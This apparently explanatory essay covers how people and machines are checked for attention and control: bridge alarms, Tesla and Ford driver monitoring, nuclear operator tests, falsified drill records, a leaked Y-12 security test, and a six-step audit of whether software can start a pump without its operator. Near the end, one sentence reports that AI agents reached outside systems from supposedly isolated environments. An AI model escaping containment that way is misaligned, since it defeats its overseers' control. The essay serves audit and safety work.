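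### How long a bridge can go unwatched

IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002) specifies the timing of the bridge alarm. Once the alarm is on, it stays quiet for 3 to 12 minutes, as set by the master. If the officer on watch doesn't press a reset button in that time, a light flashes on the bridge, and 15 seconds later an alarm sounds there. After another 15 seconds, a second alarm sounds where the master or a back-up officer is, and 90 seconds after that a third calls other crew members. On larger ships, the last delay may be up to 3 minutes, so that the master has time to reach the bridge.

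| Time since the last reset | Shortest quiet period | Longest quiet period |
|---|---|---|
| Light flashes on the bridge | 3 min | 12 min |
| Alarm sounds on the bridge | 3 min 15 s | 12 min 15 s |
| Alarm calls the master or back-up officer | 3 min 30 s | 12 min 30 s |
| Alarm calls other crew | 5 min | 14 min |
| Same, with the longest delay allowed on larger ships | 6 min 30 s | 15 min 30 s |

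If an officer presses the button and immediately falls asleep, nobody else learns of it for 12 and a half minutes on the longest setting. At 16 knots, roughly the speed of the NCL Salten when it ran aground, a ship covers 3.3 nautical miles (about 6 km) in that time. If the master then needs three minutes to reach the bridge, the ship covers 4.1 nautical miles in total. That may be acceptable in open sea, but in a fjord the ship would probably hit something first.

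At the shortest setting, the ship travels less than one nautical mile unwatched before the master hears an alarm. However, an officer on a four-hour watch would have to reset the alarm about 80 times, compared with about 20 times at the longest setting. The IMO standard reduces this burden by counting ordinary use of other bridge equipment as a reset, if that equipment can register the officer's "physical activity and mental alertness".

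These limits apply only to an officer who doesn't respond at all. An officer who wakes at the first sound, presses the button and dozes off again never triggers the master's alarm. At the longest setting, he could sleep through nearly all of a four-hour watch by pressing the button about 20 times. Under the standard, the first alarm should alert the officer without startling him, while the alarm in the cabins must be loud enough to wake sleeping people. Guards at a nuclear plant passed a similar test by waking up for radio checks.

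### The weight of a driver's legs

On January 31, 2003, a passenger train sped up after leaving Waterfall station, south of Sydney, and derailed. The crash killed seven people, including the driver, and injured about 42 (World Socialist Web Site, 2004). The driver had a sudden cardiac arrest, according to a summary of the official commission of inquiry's findings in Research Data Australia, an online catalogue. The train's deadman pedal was meant to apply the brakes in such an emergency, but the weight of his legs held it in its set position after he collapsed, so the brakes never came on.

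A routine check of the pedal would probably not have revealed the fault, because the pedal rises and the train stops when a healthy driver lifts his foot. Finding the fault required asking what a limp body does to the pedal. Staff had apparently done so, because they had reported concerns about the system as early as 1988, soon after this type of train entered service, according to Rail Express' *NSW State Rail failed to manage safety*. The railway's management did nothing to correct the fault. The train's guard was supposed to be a second safeguard, but he didn't intervene. The commission made 66 recommendations, and the state government agreed to support all of them.

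An alerter could have stopped this train, since an unconscious driver can't respond to a signal. It would have needed a short interval between signals, because the driver collapsed soon after leaving the station and the train kept accelerating. Under the IMO standard, holding down a reset button on the bridge doesn't extend the quiet period, so the alarm goes off even if something is resting on the button.

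### When the master switches the alarm off

Even a well-designed bridge alarm works only if it is switched on. The alarms on the Kairit and the NCL Salten were off, and the watch officers on both ships fell asleep.

The IMO standard requires tamper-proof equipment, but it also allows a "Manual OFF" mode in which the alarm never operates. Only the master should be able to change the mode or the length of the quiet period. If the equipment on those two ships met the standard, either the master turned the alarm off or somebody else had his means of access. An alarm that must be answered every few minutes annoys officers who are awake, so a master might turn it off for that reason.

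The standard also describes an automatic mode, in which the alarm runs only while the ship's automatic steering is on. Lloyd's Register reports that the IMO has since advised crews not to use this mode, after one of its sub-committees concluded that a ship complying with SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, cannot use it.

The 2002 standard doesn't require the alarm to record when somebody resets it or changes its mode, so a port inspector who finds the alarm on learns very little about whether it was on during earlier nights. If the alarm kept a record of mode changes that the master couldn't edit, an inspector could check this in a few minutes, as inspectors can check rounds at a nuclear plant using door-card data.

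### Hands on the wheel, eyes elsewhere

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. In August 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation because Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped at accident scenes.

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reviews 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In all 11 crashes with more detailed data, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel, yet none of the drivers tried to avoid the collision between five and two seconds before it. Only two of those drivers had been warned to pay attention in the five minutes before the crash, so by the car's measure most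 of them were doing what Tesla required.

NHTSA also reports that drivers had their hands on the wheel in the last second before the collision in 37 of 43 crashes of all kinds with detailed logs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a driver who suddenly sees a fire engine will grab the wheel.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. According to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency set aside 489 of them, for example because data were missing or another vehicle was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In the others, the car lost grip on a slippery road (145) or the driver accidentally turned off the automatic steering (111).

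NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives more detail on the frontal crashes, 13 of which were fatal. Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them, and it was at least five seconds in 59 and at least ten seconds in 19. At 70 mph, a car travels about 510 feet in five seconds. In 82% of the 135 crashes where the driver's response was known, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

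Crash files contain many inattentive drivers who passed the hands-on-wheel test, so two limits of the data don't matter much for judging it. The files cover only crashes, so they can't be used to count the drivers who had their hands on the wheel, paid attention and avoided a crash. NHTSA also acknowledges that gaps in Tesla's data leave the crash rate with Autopilot uncertain.

NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an industry outlier because it combined a weak check on the driver with capable automation that was easy to switch on. Autopilot also resisted drivers' attempts to steer, then turned off its own steering. Competing systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and resumed afterwards. Having to restart the system each time they steer gives drivers a reason not to.

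### The recall of December 2023

Tesla recalled about two million cars on December 12, 2023, to change Autopilot's controls. The car now checks drivers more closely just after they switch Autopilot on and when the car approaches traffic lights or similar controls off the highway. Warnings are larger on some models, and a driver who repeatedly ignores them cannot use Autopilot for a week. A new option lets drivers switch Autopilot on with one pull of a lever instead of two, which makes it clearer when the car has stopped steering.

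The day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened a second one into whether the recall worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter sent to Tesla that May, lists several doubts. The one-pull option was off by default on cars already on the road, and a driver could change the setting while driving. Tesla had also adjusted the sensitivity of the new checks after introducing them. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera obscured, NHTSA's engineers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. This suggests much of the improvement depended on the camera.

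By then, 20 cars with the new software had crashed in one of the three ways NHTSA had identified. That is about four a month, compared with about 17 a month in the year to August 2023. These figures do not establish that crashes fell by three-quarters, because the later count was preliminary, crash reports arrive late, and not every car received the update at once.

A fair comparison of crash rates requires the distance driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage on Autopilot with and without the update, and for the number of warnings in each group. With those figures it could compare the two groups' crash rates during the same weeks, on the same roads and in the same weather. This is close to an experiment, although owners didn't get the update in random order. The comparison was possible only for a limited time, because 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) had the new software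 by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

That figure measures how many cars Tesla updated, not whether their drivers pay attention. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that in September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government to act on 43 videos, collected by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. Seventeen date from 2026. Some may be staged, and they can't show how often drivers fall asleep. But if even a few are genuine, the new checks don't reliably keep drivers awake.

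NHTSA is also investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, which still requires an attentive driver. One inquiry, opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars and more than 50 reports of traffic violations. Another concerns how the system performs in poor visibility. If the software starts to run a red light or can't detect a hazard in fog, only the driver can intervene.

### A camera that missed the glances

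A car that lets its driver take both hands off the wheel has to check attention some other way, and Ford's BlueCruise uses a driver-facing camera. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* describes how, in early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise on drove into stationary vehicles at highway speed.

In San Antonio, a Ford hit a car that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the stopped car's driver. Skores (2026) reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that the Ford's driver was probably distracted by the navigation system. Eight days later in Philadelphia, a Ford killed two people. According to the NTSB, its driver was drunk, had probably been using a phone, and was going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or swerved.

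The NTSB found that the monitoring was ineffective because drivers could glance away from the road without the system detecting it. It asked for better detection of distraction and for a federal requirement to record crash data, as there is currently no such requirement. Ford pointed out that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. These findings are compatible, because a camera may work as designed and still allow glances that are too long. Two crashes are too few to establish how often the system fails, and the drunk driver might have reacted too late even with his eyes on the road.

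### Which designs prove attention

| Design | What the person must do | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| Pedal or handle | Keep up steady pressure | Something is pressing on it |
| Train alerter or bridge alarm | Act when prompted | Somebody was awake at that moment |
| Steering torque | Keep a hand on the wheel | Something is turning the wheel slightly |
| Camera | Look at the road | The eyes point the right way |
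| Planted signal, such as the placard at River Bend | Notice and report a change in the equipment | The person was watching the equipment at that moment |

Only the planted signal tests whether the person is paying attention. The camera is the best of the others, because a driver who isn't looking at the road can't see a stopped car on it. But the camera can't detect that a driver is looking straight at the car while thinking about something else. An alerter is good at detecting a dead or unconscious driver but much worse at detecting a drowsy one.

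Control-room software could regularly plant test signals, such as a harmless false reading, and record whether the operator reports them. Suppose an operator is inattentive half the time. One signal at a random moment in each shift would fail to catch his inattention on half of his shifts, but the chance of failing five shifts in a row is about 3%. However, an operator who knows that some readings are false may dismiss a true one, so the signals would have to be rare, easy to cancel and absent whenever something is actually wrong.

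A failed test is useful only if it alerts someone who will act. The bridge alarm does this well because it wakes the master. At Peach Bottom, where shift superintendents tolerated sleeping on duty and sometimes slept themselves, an alarm that called only the superintendent would have changed little. It would have had to alert someone outside the shift, and preferably sound in the resident inspectors' office as well.

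## Testing whether the crew is competent

A planted signal can show that an operator noticed a change in the equipment, but not that he knows what to do about it. To check that, the NRC requires operators to keep passing tests after they get their licences, a process it calls requalification. The plant's owner normally writes and marks these tests, and the NRC checks that work.

### The examination and the operating test

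An operator must pass an operating test every calendar year and a written examination in every two-year training programme. Inspectors follow the NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2025), which sets out what both should contain.

In the operating test, an evaluator watches the operator carry out at least five tasks, normally including two in the simulator or control room and two in the plant. In at least two of these tasks, the usual method fails and the operator has to find another. Each operator also takes part in at least two simulated emergencies, each of which should include at least five malfunctions and two actions that the owner has designated as critical.

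Every two years, at least two NRC inspectors spend a week at the plant while the owner tests its crews. The inspection takes about 96 hours, including office work. The inspectors read at least one version of the written examination, ten tasks and four emergency scenarios. They count a question as flawed if the operator can look up the answer or if the wording hints at it. They also watch part of an operating test and decide whether they agree with each pass or fail they saw the owner's evaluators give. Resident inspectors watch four training or examination sessions a year, and four periods of demanding work in the real control room, such as a reactor startup. These figures predate the inspection cuts of 2026.

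Crews take the tests in different weeks, so an early crew could tell a later one what to expect. The NRC expects more than half of the questions, tasks and events to be new each week, and owners have to keep operators who have finished a task away from those who haven't. Operators who helped write a test can't be tested on their own questions. Owners still have to enforce these rules, as the falsified examination at River Bend shows.

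### What a pass rate shows

If more than 20% of a plant's operators or crews fail the owner's tests, the NRC treats this as a performance deficiency, though usually not as a violation. At a plant with five crews, one failed crew is exactly 20%, so two must fail to cross the threshold. At 50%, the NRC considers a deeper inspection of the training programme. If it loses confidence in the owner's tests, it can run its own.

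If everybody at a plant passes, the crews may be excellent or the tests may be easy, and the pass rate alone doesn't show which. An owner close to the 20% threshold also has a reason to mark generously. The inspectors' judgement of how hard the tests were and how fairly the owner marked them is therefore more informative than the pass rate.

Even a fair test covers little of what could go wrong. Suppose a crew would mishandle one of 20 possible major accidents. An annual test with two different accidents chosen at random has a one in ten chance of exposing this weakness. Owners choose the accidents deliberately and may reasonably favour the most likely or most dangerous, but this leaves the crew untested on rare accidents.

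### What a simulator can and cannot reveal

A plant's simulator copies its control room and runs on a computer model of its reactor, so a crew can practise responding to accidents that would be too dangerous to cause in a real plant. Evaluators can see whether the operators deal with the most urgent alarms first, follow the right procedure, communicate clearly and act in time. A simulator test could have shown that the crew at Hanbit 1 didn't know when to shut the reactor down.

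The simulator's model has to respond realistically only to the conditions its designers built it for, so it will not include an accident they did not foresee. Owners compare the model with data from the real plant or with the best available estimates, and they must keep a list of its faults for the NRC. The simulator can also stop matching the plant if the owner changes the real control room and forgets to update the simulator, so the NRC tells inspectors to look at recent modifications.

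A simulator test is also a poor imitation of an ordinary shift. The crew knows that something is about to go wrong, whereas on most nights at a reactor nothing does. An operator who would doze through the first alarm at 4 a.m. can do well in a test at 10 a.m. The resident inspectors partly make up for this by visiting the real control room, but four visits a year are too few to cover many crews or nights.

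### Training and drills that did not happen

Records of training and drills are easier to forge than test results, because often only the trainer writes them. In September 1984 the NRC received an allegation that someone had falsified a guard's training records at the Limerick nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Investigators found false records for more than 40 current and former armed guards, made on the orders of supervisors and managers at the security contractor, according to the NRC's *Conviction for Falsification of Security Training Records* (1987). A federal court convicted two of the contractor's former employees. In July 1987 it sentenced the site manager to six months in prison and a $30,000 fine, and the operations captain to five years' probation.

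At the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin, one trainer ran the drills for the fire brigade, the employees who fight fires until outside help arrives. The plant's licence required a drill every quarter. From at least August 2009 to December 2011, the trainer mostly held classroom discussions instead and recorded them as drills. He marked on the forms that the brigade had gone to the right place, put on protective gear and breathing apparatus, and called the control room. Four of the sessions had fewer than the required five members.

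The NRC's *Kewaunee Power Station* (2013) explains how he could do this for more than two years. He was the drill's controller and observer, played the part of the control room, and filled in the evaluation. Brigade members saw only an attendance sheet, so they had no reason to object. NRC staff noticed the problem in December 2011, when they came to inspect the annual fire drill and reviewed the records of earlier ones. Door-card data then supported the brigade members' account that nobody had gone to the places named on the forms.

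Once real drills began in 2012, every brigade passed, but the evaluations started to list things to improve, which the earlier ones had not done. Inspectors elsewhere could look for evaluations that never list anything to improve, because real drills rarely go perfectly. The NRC proposed a $70,000 fine in 2013, days before the plant closed permanently.

The US Geological Survey runs a small research reactor in Denver. In April 2017 its supervisor prepared documents falsely showing that all the operators had completed their required training, and gave them to a visiting NRC inspector. The NRC proposed a fine of $7,250 in its *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2018). The Geological Survey removed the supervisor from the reactor, paused the reactor's operation at power, and began asking each person to sign for the training they attended.

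Signatures make it harder for one person to invent a whole session, but trainees can sign falsely too. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Training at the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge Reservation* (2005) found that some guards at the Oak Ridge sites in Tennessee had signed attendance rosters for refresher training they never received. At Kewaunee, a genuine attendance sheet would have shown only that people had sat in a classroom. Door-card data, or a simulator's record of when it ran and what the crew did, would be better evidence.

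### Drills with and without warning

| Test | What the crew knows beforehand | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Announced drill | The date and often the task | The crew can do the task when it is ready |
| Unannounced drill | Nothing | The people on shift that day can do it |
| Force-on-force exercise | The date, but not the target or the route | The guards can stop an attack they did not prepare for |

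An unannounced drill is better evidence of everyday readiness than an announced one, but it interrupts people who are running a plant, so owners are tempted to hold it where it won't disrupt operations. Kewaunee held unannounced drills in those years, but the simulated fires were in a warehouse, an office and two break rooms, none of which contained equipment needed to shut the reactor down safely. A plant therefore needs both announced and unannounced drills, and an inspector should check where they took place as well as how many there were.

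A force-on-force exercise tests the guards with a mock attack. Both sides wear laser equipment that registers simulated hits. The guards have to put it on beforehand, so they can't be completely surprised. The exercise's value depends on keeping the plan of attack secret.

### The guards who won all four battles

The Y-12 complex at Oak Ridge makes components for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. On June 26, 2003, its guards fought off four mock attacks. The site's manager became suspicious because computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the guards had been shown the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did or told others. The inspectors watched the simulations and saw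 that certain early events would reveal which attack was under way. They called the results "tainted" and advised against relying on them.

A win is nearly worthless as evidence of competence if the guards knew the plan in advance, because weak guards are then much more likely to win too. Suppose a strong force wins 90% of surprise attacks and a weak one 30%. If an inspector initially thinks the two equally likely, a win should make him 75% confident that the force is strong. If the weak force knows the plan and wins 85% of the time, a win should make him only 51% confident. The test at Y-12 was also supposed to check the simulations, but afterward nobody could tell whether the simulations had been too pessimistic or the guards had used what they saw.

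Current and former guards described similar behaviour going back to the mid-1980s. They alleged that managers had told them which building and wall the attackers would target, replaced weaker guards with the best ones, and kept extra armed guards on standby. Some guards had allegedly covered the laser sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline. The inspectors interviewed more than 30 people and found these accounts credible, but had no documents to confirm them. The two employees named as taking part denied giving out secret information.

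The security contractor, Wackenhut, helped plan the tests that its own guards took, and the inspectors recommended that the department reconsider this arrangement. For the standby guards, the company had already adopted the simple remedy of recording where everyone was at a given moment and starting the exercise from those positions.

Nine years later a different test at Y-12 leaked. Inspectors had come to test the guards after a security breach in July 2012. According to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the department emailed the test to the site's main contractor, which passed it to the guard company, and it reached shift captains and the people under them. The guards treated it as a "training aid", although its heading identified it as the test key. The inspector general doubted their claim that they had not meant to cheat but couldn't disprove it. The department's email had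 not told the recipient to keep the test secret, so the leak may have begun as carelessness.

### The decision of April 2026

The NRC has run force-on-force exercises at power plants since 1991. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that by 1998 the agency had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and that guards at 27 had failed to stop mock attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown. Edwin Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists and is a long-standing critic of the agency. He adds that the plants had strengthened their security before the exercises, so they might have done worse on an ordinary day.

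The NRC cancelled the programme in the summer of 1998 and reinstated it after staff who objected went to the press. A 2005 law requires the agency to evaluate each plant's security at least every three years, including a force-on-force exercise, and to reduce conflicts of interest that could influence the result. Lyman writes that about 5 to 10% of plants have failed each year since then.

The commissioners approved the cut in security inspection on April 3, 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports a drop from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, or 41 to 48%. Two new procedures replace eight of the eleven old ones, including those on security training and fitness for duty. Resident inspectors carry out one, which takes 16 to 24 hours a year. Regional inspectors carry out the other, choosing samples from eight areas. Guards'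 training records, the kind falsified at Limerick, are now one of several things regional inspectors can choose to sample.

The NRC will continue to run one exercise at each plant during the current three-year cycle, which began in January 2026. After that, the owner will run the exercise and the NRC will only observe. In their memo, the commissioners ask the staff for a transition plan by June 2028 and anticipate that the NRC will stop supplying the mock attackers and laser equipment.

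In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the NRC's staff had instead proposed that the agency run two exercises in a single visit and observe none of the owner's. They argued that a single exercise may end quickly, involve few of the guards, or test only one narrow route of attack. The commissioners did accept the staff's proposal to stop labelling results "effective", "ineffective" or "indeterminate".

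Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that the agency would still choose the target inside the plant, and that owners would make the exercises more realistic because they know their buildings better. He expects both sides to learn more once they stop worrying about who won. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) argues that inspectors should assess a plant's security as a whole instead of checking separate requirements.

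The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) calls the new arrangement a "stage-managed event" and argues that it violates the 2005 law. The legal argument is uncertain. The law requires the NRC to conduct the evaluation that includes the exercise, and lets the agency decide which measures against conflicts of interest are necessary.

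The stronger objection is practical. Groom's assurance covers only the target, but owners will also have a say in how the attackers break in. At Y-12, the guards allegedly learned which wall the attackers would come through. An owner can reduce this risk by keeping the staff who plan the test apart from its guards and their managers. If the owner also hires the attackers, the conflict of interest is harder to remove, because they would be working for the company that wants them to lose.

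The staff wanted to model the exercises partly on how owners prepare examinations for reactor operators. That system has safeguards that the new exercises may lack. Inspectors check each pass or fail they observe, a high failure rate has consequences, and the NRC can take over the testing. The commissioners told the staff to act promptly if security declines significantly, but a decline will be harder to see without labels for the results.

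### Whether the crew can still run the plant by hand

Operators who rarely control a process themselves may lose the skill, and ordinary work gives them little chance to notice. An owner could check for this by adapting the existing operating test. That test already requires the usual method to fail in two of every five tasks, and it could also require the automation to fail in a fixed share of them.

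The failure would have to come without warning, partway through a normal simulated shift, because a crew expecting it would pay unusual attention. In some tests the software should stop, which is easy to notice. In others it should keep running and slowly do the wrong thing. The evaluator would record how long the crew took to notice the failure and to gain control, and whether the plant stayed within its limits. Someone other than the owner should choose the failures and keep them secret.

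The owner should test whoever is on shift, as in Wackenhut's remedy at Oak Ridge. The test should use no more than the minimum crew, because an owner that has used automation to cut its crews may have skilled operators but too few to run the plant by hand.

The owner could measure how quickly the skill fades by testing some crews a month after manual practice and others after six months. If the second group does clearly worse, the owner could shorten the time between practice sessions. A plant with six crews would have too few results to tell a real decline from chance, so several plants would have to combine their results.

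The simulator would need to include the automation and its faults, not just the reactor. Even then, a good result would show only that the crew could run the plant if its manual controls worked. Where it is safe, crews could also run part of the real plant by hand for a few hours to test the people and the controls together.

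## Auditing whether machines can act without the operator

A crew that can run the plant by hand still doesn't control it if a computer can start the machinery without them. Watching the crew won't reveal this, so an auditor has to study and then test the control architecture, meaning the sensors, computers, networks, switches and people through which commands reach the machinery.

### What control means

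An operator controls an action, such as starting a pump, if he gets true information about the plant, can start and stop the action himself, and no other command path can bypass him. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. An operator who reads a false tank level may start the pump at the wrong moment even though nothing has overridden his commands. Another may have accurate gauges and a working switch, but a computer can also control the pump.

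Owners describe many arrangements as keeping a person in charge, and the differences show when the person does nothing.

| The operator's role | What happens if he does nothing | How to test the role |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | The machine doesn't act | Withhold approval and see whether it acts anyway |
| Can veto | The machine acts | Refuse the action and see whether it stops in time |
| Only watches | The machine acts | No test is needed, since he has no command to give |

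A veto is useful only if the operator has time to use it. If software waits 30 seconds before opening a valve but the operator needs two minutes to check whether it should open, he has to guess whether to refuse. In load following under the NRC's Part 53, an automated system may exercise the veto instead of a person.

Some actions shouldn't need approval. An emergency shutdown, for example, has to work even if the operators are asleep. The owner should therefore declare which actions need a person's approval, which a person can veto and which are automatic, so that an auditor can test each claim.

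### How engineers keep software away from the machinery

The simplest safeguard is a wire from the operator's switch directly to the machine, because software can't block a command that doesn't pass through it. This hardwired control doesn't stop a computer from acting too, which depends on how the computer is connected. If its output and the operator's switch are in series, one after the other on the same circuit, current flows only when both are closed, so the computer can't start the machine alone. If they are in parallel, either can start it. A switch in series is a simple interlock, a device that blocks an action until some condition holds.

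Reactors have several redundant protection channels, so that the system still works when one fails. Redundancy doesn't help if every channel runs the same faulty program. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), a guide for staff who review digital systems, calls this a common-cause failure and describes two effects. The system may fail to act when needed, or it may act when not needed, which the NRC calls "spurious actuation".

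The commissioners revised their policy on common-cause failures in digital instrumentation and control in May 2023. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Veil, 2023) requires the owner to analyse each potential failure and show that the plant can prevent it or cope with it, or that it adds little risk. The main control room must also have displays and manual controls that the same fault is unlikely to disable, so that operators can monitor the plant and start the critical safety functions themselves.

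The policy is less useful to an auditor than it first appears. Under a concession that dates from 1993, the manual controls don't have to be hardwired. An owner may route them through a second computer with different software, in which case the auditor can't confirm their independence by following a wire. An owner may also propose another approach if the plant is equally safe. The main limitation is that the policy ensures that operators can act when the software fails, but doesn't prevent the software from acting without them. This is reasonable for a protection system, which is supposed to shut a reactor down without waiting for anyone. The crew at Hanbit 1 didn't recognise that they had to shut down, so a manual control alone would have been a poor safeguard.

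Another rule, in the NRC's design criteria, comes closer to preventing bypasses. It limits connections between the protection system and the ordinary control system so that "safety is not significantly impaired". Deciding how much connection is acceptable still requires judgement.

Refineries and chemical plants have a similar division under IEC 61511, an international standard for industrial safety systems. The ordinary control system keeps the process steady. A separate safety system, made up of sensors, a computer called a logic solver, and devices such as shut-off valves, stops the process when it passes a limit. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) gives an example in which a rising measurement first triggers an alarm that prompts the operator to act. The safety system then shuts the process down, and a mechanical device is the last resort. The standard also normally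 calls for a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that bypasses the logic solver.

According to the *Functional Safety Podcast* from Kenexis, a consultancy, the standard doesn't let an owner claim that the ordinary control system reduces a risk by more than a factor of 10. If an accident would happen once in ten years without the system, the owner may assume no better than once in a hundred years with it. Kenexis adds that a standby controller doesn't count as redundancy. It would probably run the same program, so it could make the same mistake.

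In practice, safety systems are becoming less separate from control systems. 61508 Association (2023), a presentation by an industry group, describes older safety systems as typically independent and "air gapped", meaning not connected to any other system by a network. Newer ones may share a network with the control system, and with it the workstation that engineers use to program both. A few put both functions in the same logic solver. Integrated systems are increasingly common, and according to the presentation all these designs will have independent certification, so an auditor can't tell from a certificate whether the two systems are separate. A shared workstation deserves particular attention because someone who takes it over may be able to change both the control program and the safety program meant to catch its errors.

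A one-way data link lets readings leave a plant but can't carry commands back in. The NRC accepts such a device as one means of preventing unauthorised electronic access to a reactor's safety systems. But the plant still needs software updates, and a technician who brings them in on a laptop bypasses the link.

Technicians also have to switch protections off temporarily to test or repair them. A bypass register should record who disabled what, why, and when somebody restored it. A second register should list maintenance connections, such as a supplier's remote access. An empty register may mean that nobody fills it in, just as Kewaunee's drill evaluations never listed anything to improve. Adding AI makes these records more important. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and government agencies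 from six other countries, lists "safety-process bypasses" among the risks of putting AI into industrial control systems.

### One pump and one key

Suppose a waterworks has a pump that adds chlorine solution to drinking water, and its owner says that the pump starts only when an operator turns a key in the control room. An auditor can check this claim in six steps.

The first step is to get the declared architecture in writing, including wiring and network diagrams, the approved software versions, both registers and a list of everyone with remote access. In this case the diagrams show a wire from the key to the motor starter, the heavy switch that connects the pump to its power supply. They also show a computer that adjusts the pump's speed through an electronic drive.

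In the second step, the auditor lists everything that could put current through the pump's motor. He should work backwards from the motor, because working forwards from the key would mostly lead him along the path the owner declared.

| Path to the pump | Declared? | Can it start the pump without a turn of the key? |
|---|---|---|
| Key switch | Yes | No |
| Computer output in parallel with the key, left from an old automatic mode | No | Yes |
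| Start button inside the electrical cabinet, for repairs | No | Yes, for anyone who can open the cabinet |
| Network port on the drive | Only for setting the speed | Yes, if the drive's settings accept start commands |
| Automatic restart after a power cut | No | Yes, if someone left the key on |

These paths aren't necessarily malicious. Engineers add such features for convenience, and a later owner may not know they exist. The auditor should trace the chlorine as well as the electricity. If a valve lets the solution flow into the water by gravity, software that can open the valve can add chlorine without the pump.

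Third, he inspects the wiring itself, because diagrams go out of date. He opens the cabinet, follows each cable and uses a meter to check which points connect. He looks for unlabelled cables, wireless modems and loose wires that join two terminals. This may take an afternoon for one pump, so at a plant with thousands of motors and valves he has to concentrate on the ones that could do the most harm.

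The fourth step is to test the pump without the human input. The owner first isolates the pump so that no chlorine can reach the water, and the auditor puts the key in his pocket. The auditor then has staff recreate the conditions that would have triggered the old automatic mode, and send start commands from the engineers' workstation and through the supplier's remote connection. He watches the motor starter instead of the screen, because the screen might show the pump as stopped while it runs. For the power-cut test, he needs to put the key back and leave it turned on.

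He then tests the rest of the definition of control. While the computer is signaling the pump to keep running, he turns the key off and checks that the pump stops. He changes the real chlorine level in a test vessel and compares a gauge on the vessel with the operator's display. He also tries to send data into and out of any network that the owner calls isolated. In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems from environments described as isolated, so auditors have to test isolation rather than rely on a diagram.

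Fifth, the auditor compares the installed software with the approved version. He can do this by comparing their hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from files. Changing even one character of a file changes its hash. The auditor should read the software out of the controller with his own equipment, since a tampered controller could report the hash of the approved version. He also has to compare the settings, because on this pump the drive's program might match while one changed setting allows the drive to accept start commands from the network.

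Last, the auditor repeats the relevant parts of the audit after every change. The NRC warns that digital modifications can connect functions that used to be in separate equipment, which introduces new ways to fail. A replacement drive with a wireless port could invalidate the whole audit, even if the key and its wire are unchanged.

The owner could make later audits much easier by rewiring the key's contact in series with every other path for starting the pump. The computer, the cabinet button and the drive's port could then start the pump only while the key is on. A starter that drops out when the power fails, and needs a fresh turn of the key, would prevent the automatic restart. Auditors could then concentrate on the key circuit and on any other way chlorine could reach the water.

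### Software that nobody can test completely

The pump is easy to check because a person can follow each wire, but a program is much harder. A controller with 30 on/off inputs can receive more than a billion combinations, and an auditor testing one a second would need 34 years to try them all. Even that would test each combination only once, and a program with a memory may respond differently depending on what came before. The NRC concludes that digital systems, apart from a few relatively simple ones, "cannot be fully tested".

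A test can show that the software is able to start the pump without the key, but if the pump stays off, the software may still be able to start it. The last device before the machine should therefore be simple enough to inspect completely. An auditor who finds the key switch wired in series with the pump knows that the software can't start the pump alone, even without understanding the software.

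The interlock doesn't protect the operator from false information. Software that can't start the pump could still show him a chlorine reading below the true level, and he would turn the key himself. He needs at least one gauge whose signal doesn't pass through that software. An auditor should check that he looks at it, because even an independent gauge is nearly useless in a distant cabinet.

Comparing software versions is also weaker evidence when the software is an AI model. The fingerprint can confirm that the owner installed the model it declared, but it doesn't show how the model will respond in untested situations. If the model keeps learning while it runs, there may be no fixed version to compare. CISA lists drift in process models over time as a risk.

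Software can also change between audits. If the owner updates it every month and the auditor comes once a year, the auditor sees only one of about twelve versions. A protected log of every installation, with a copy of each version, would let the auditor check the others later. It wouldn't undo anything a bad version had already done, which is another reason to rely on wiring where possible. Wiring can be changed too, but only by someone on site, and a numbered seal on the cabinet may reveal the change.

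### Uber's human reviewers

An audit of the machinery can establish that nothing happens without the operator's approval, but not that the operator considers each action before approving it. An operator who turns the key whenever the software prompts them to has, in practice, no more influence than one who only watches.

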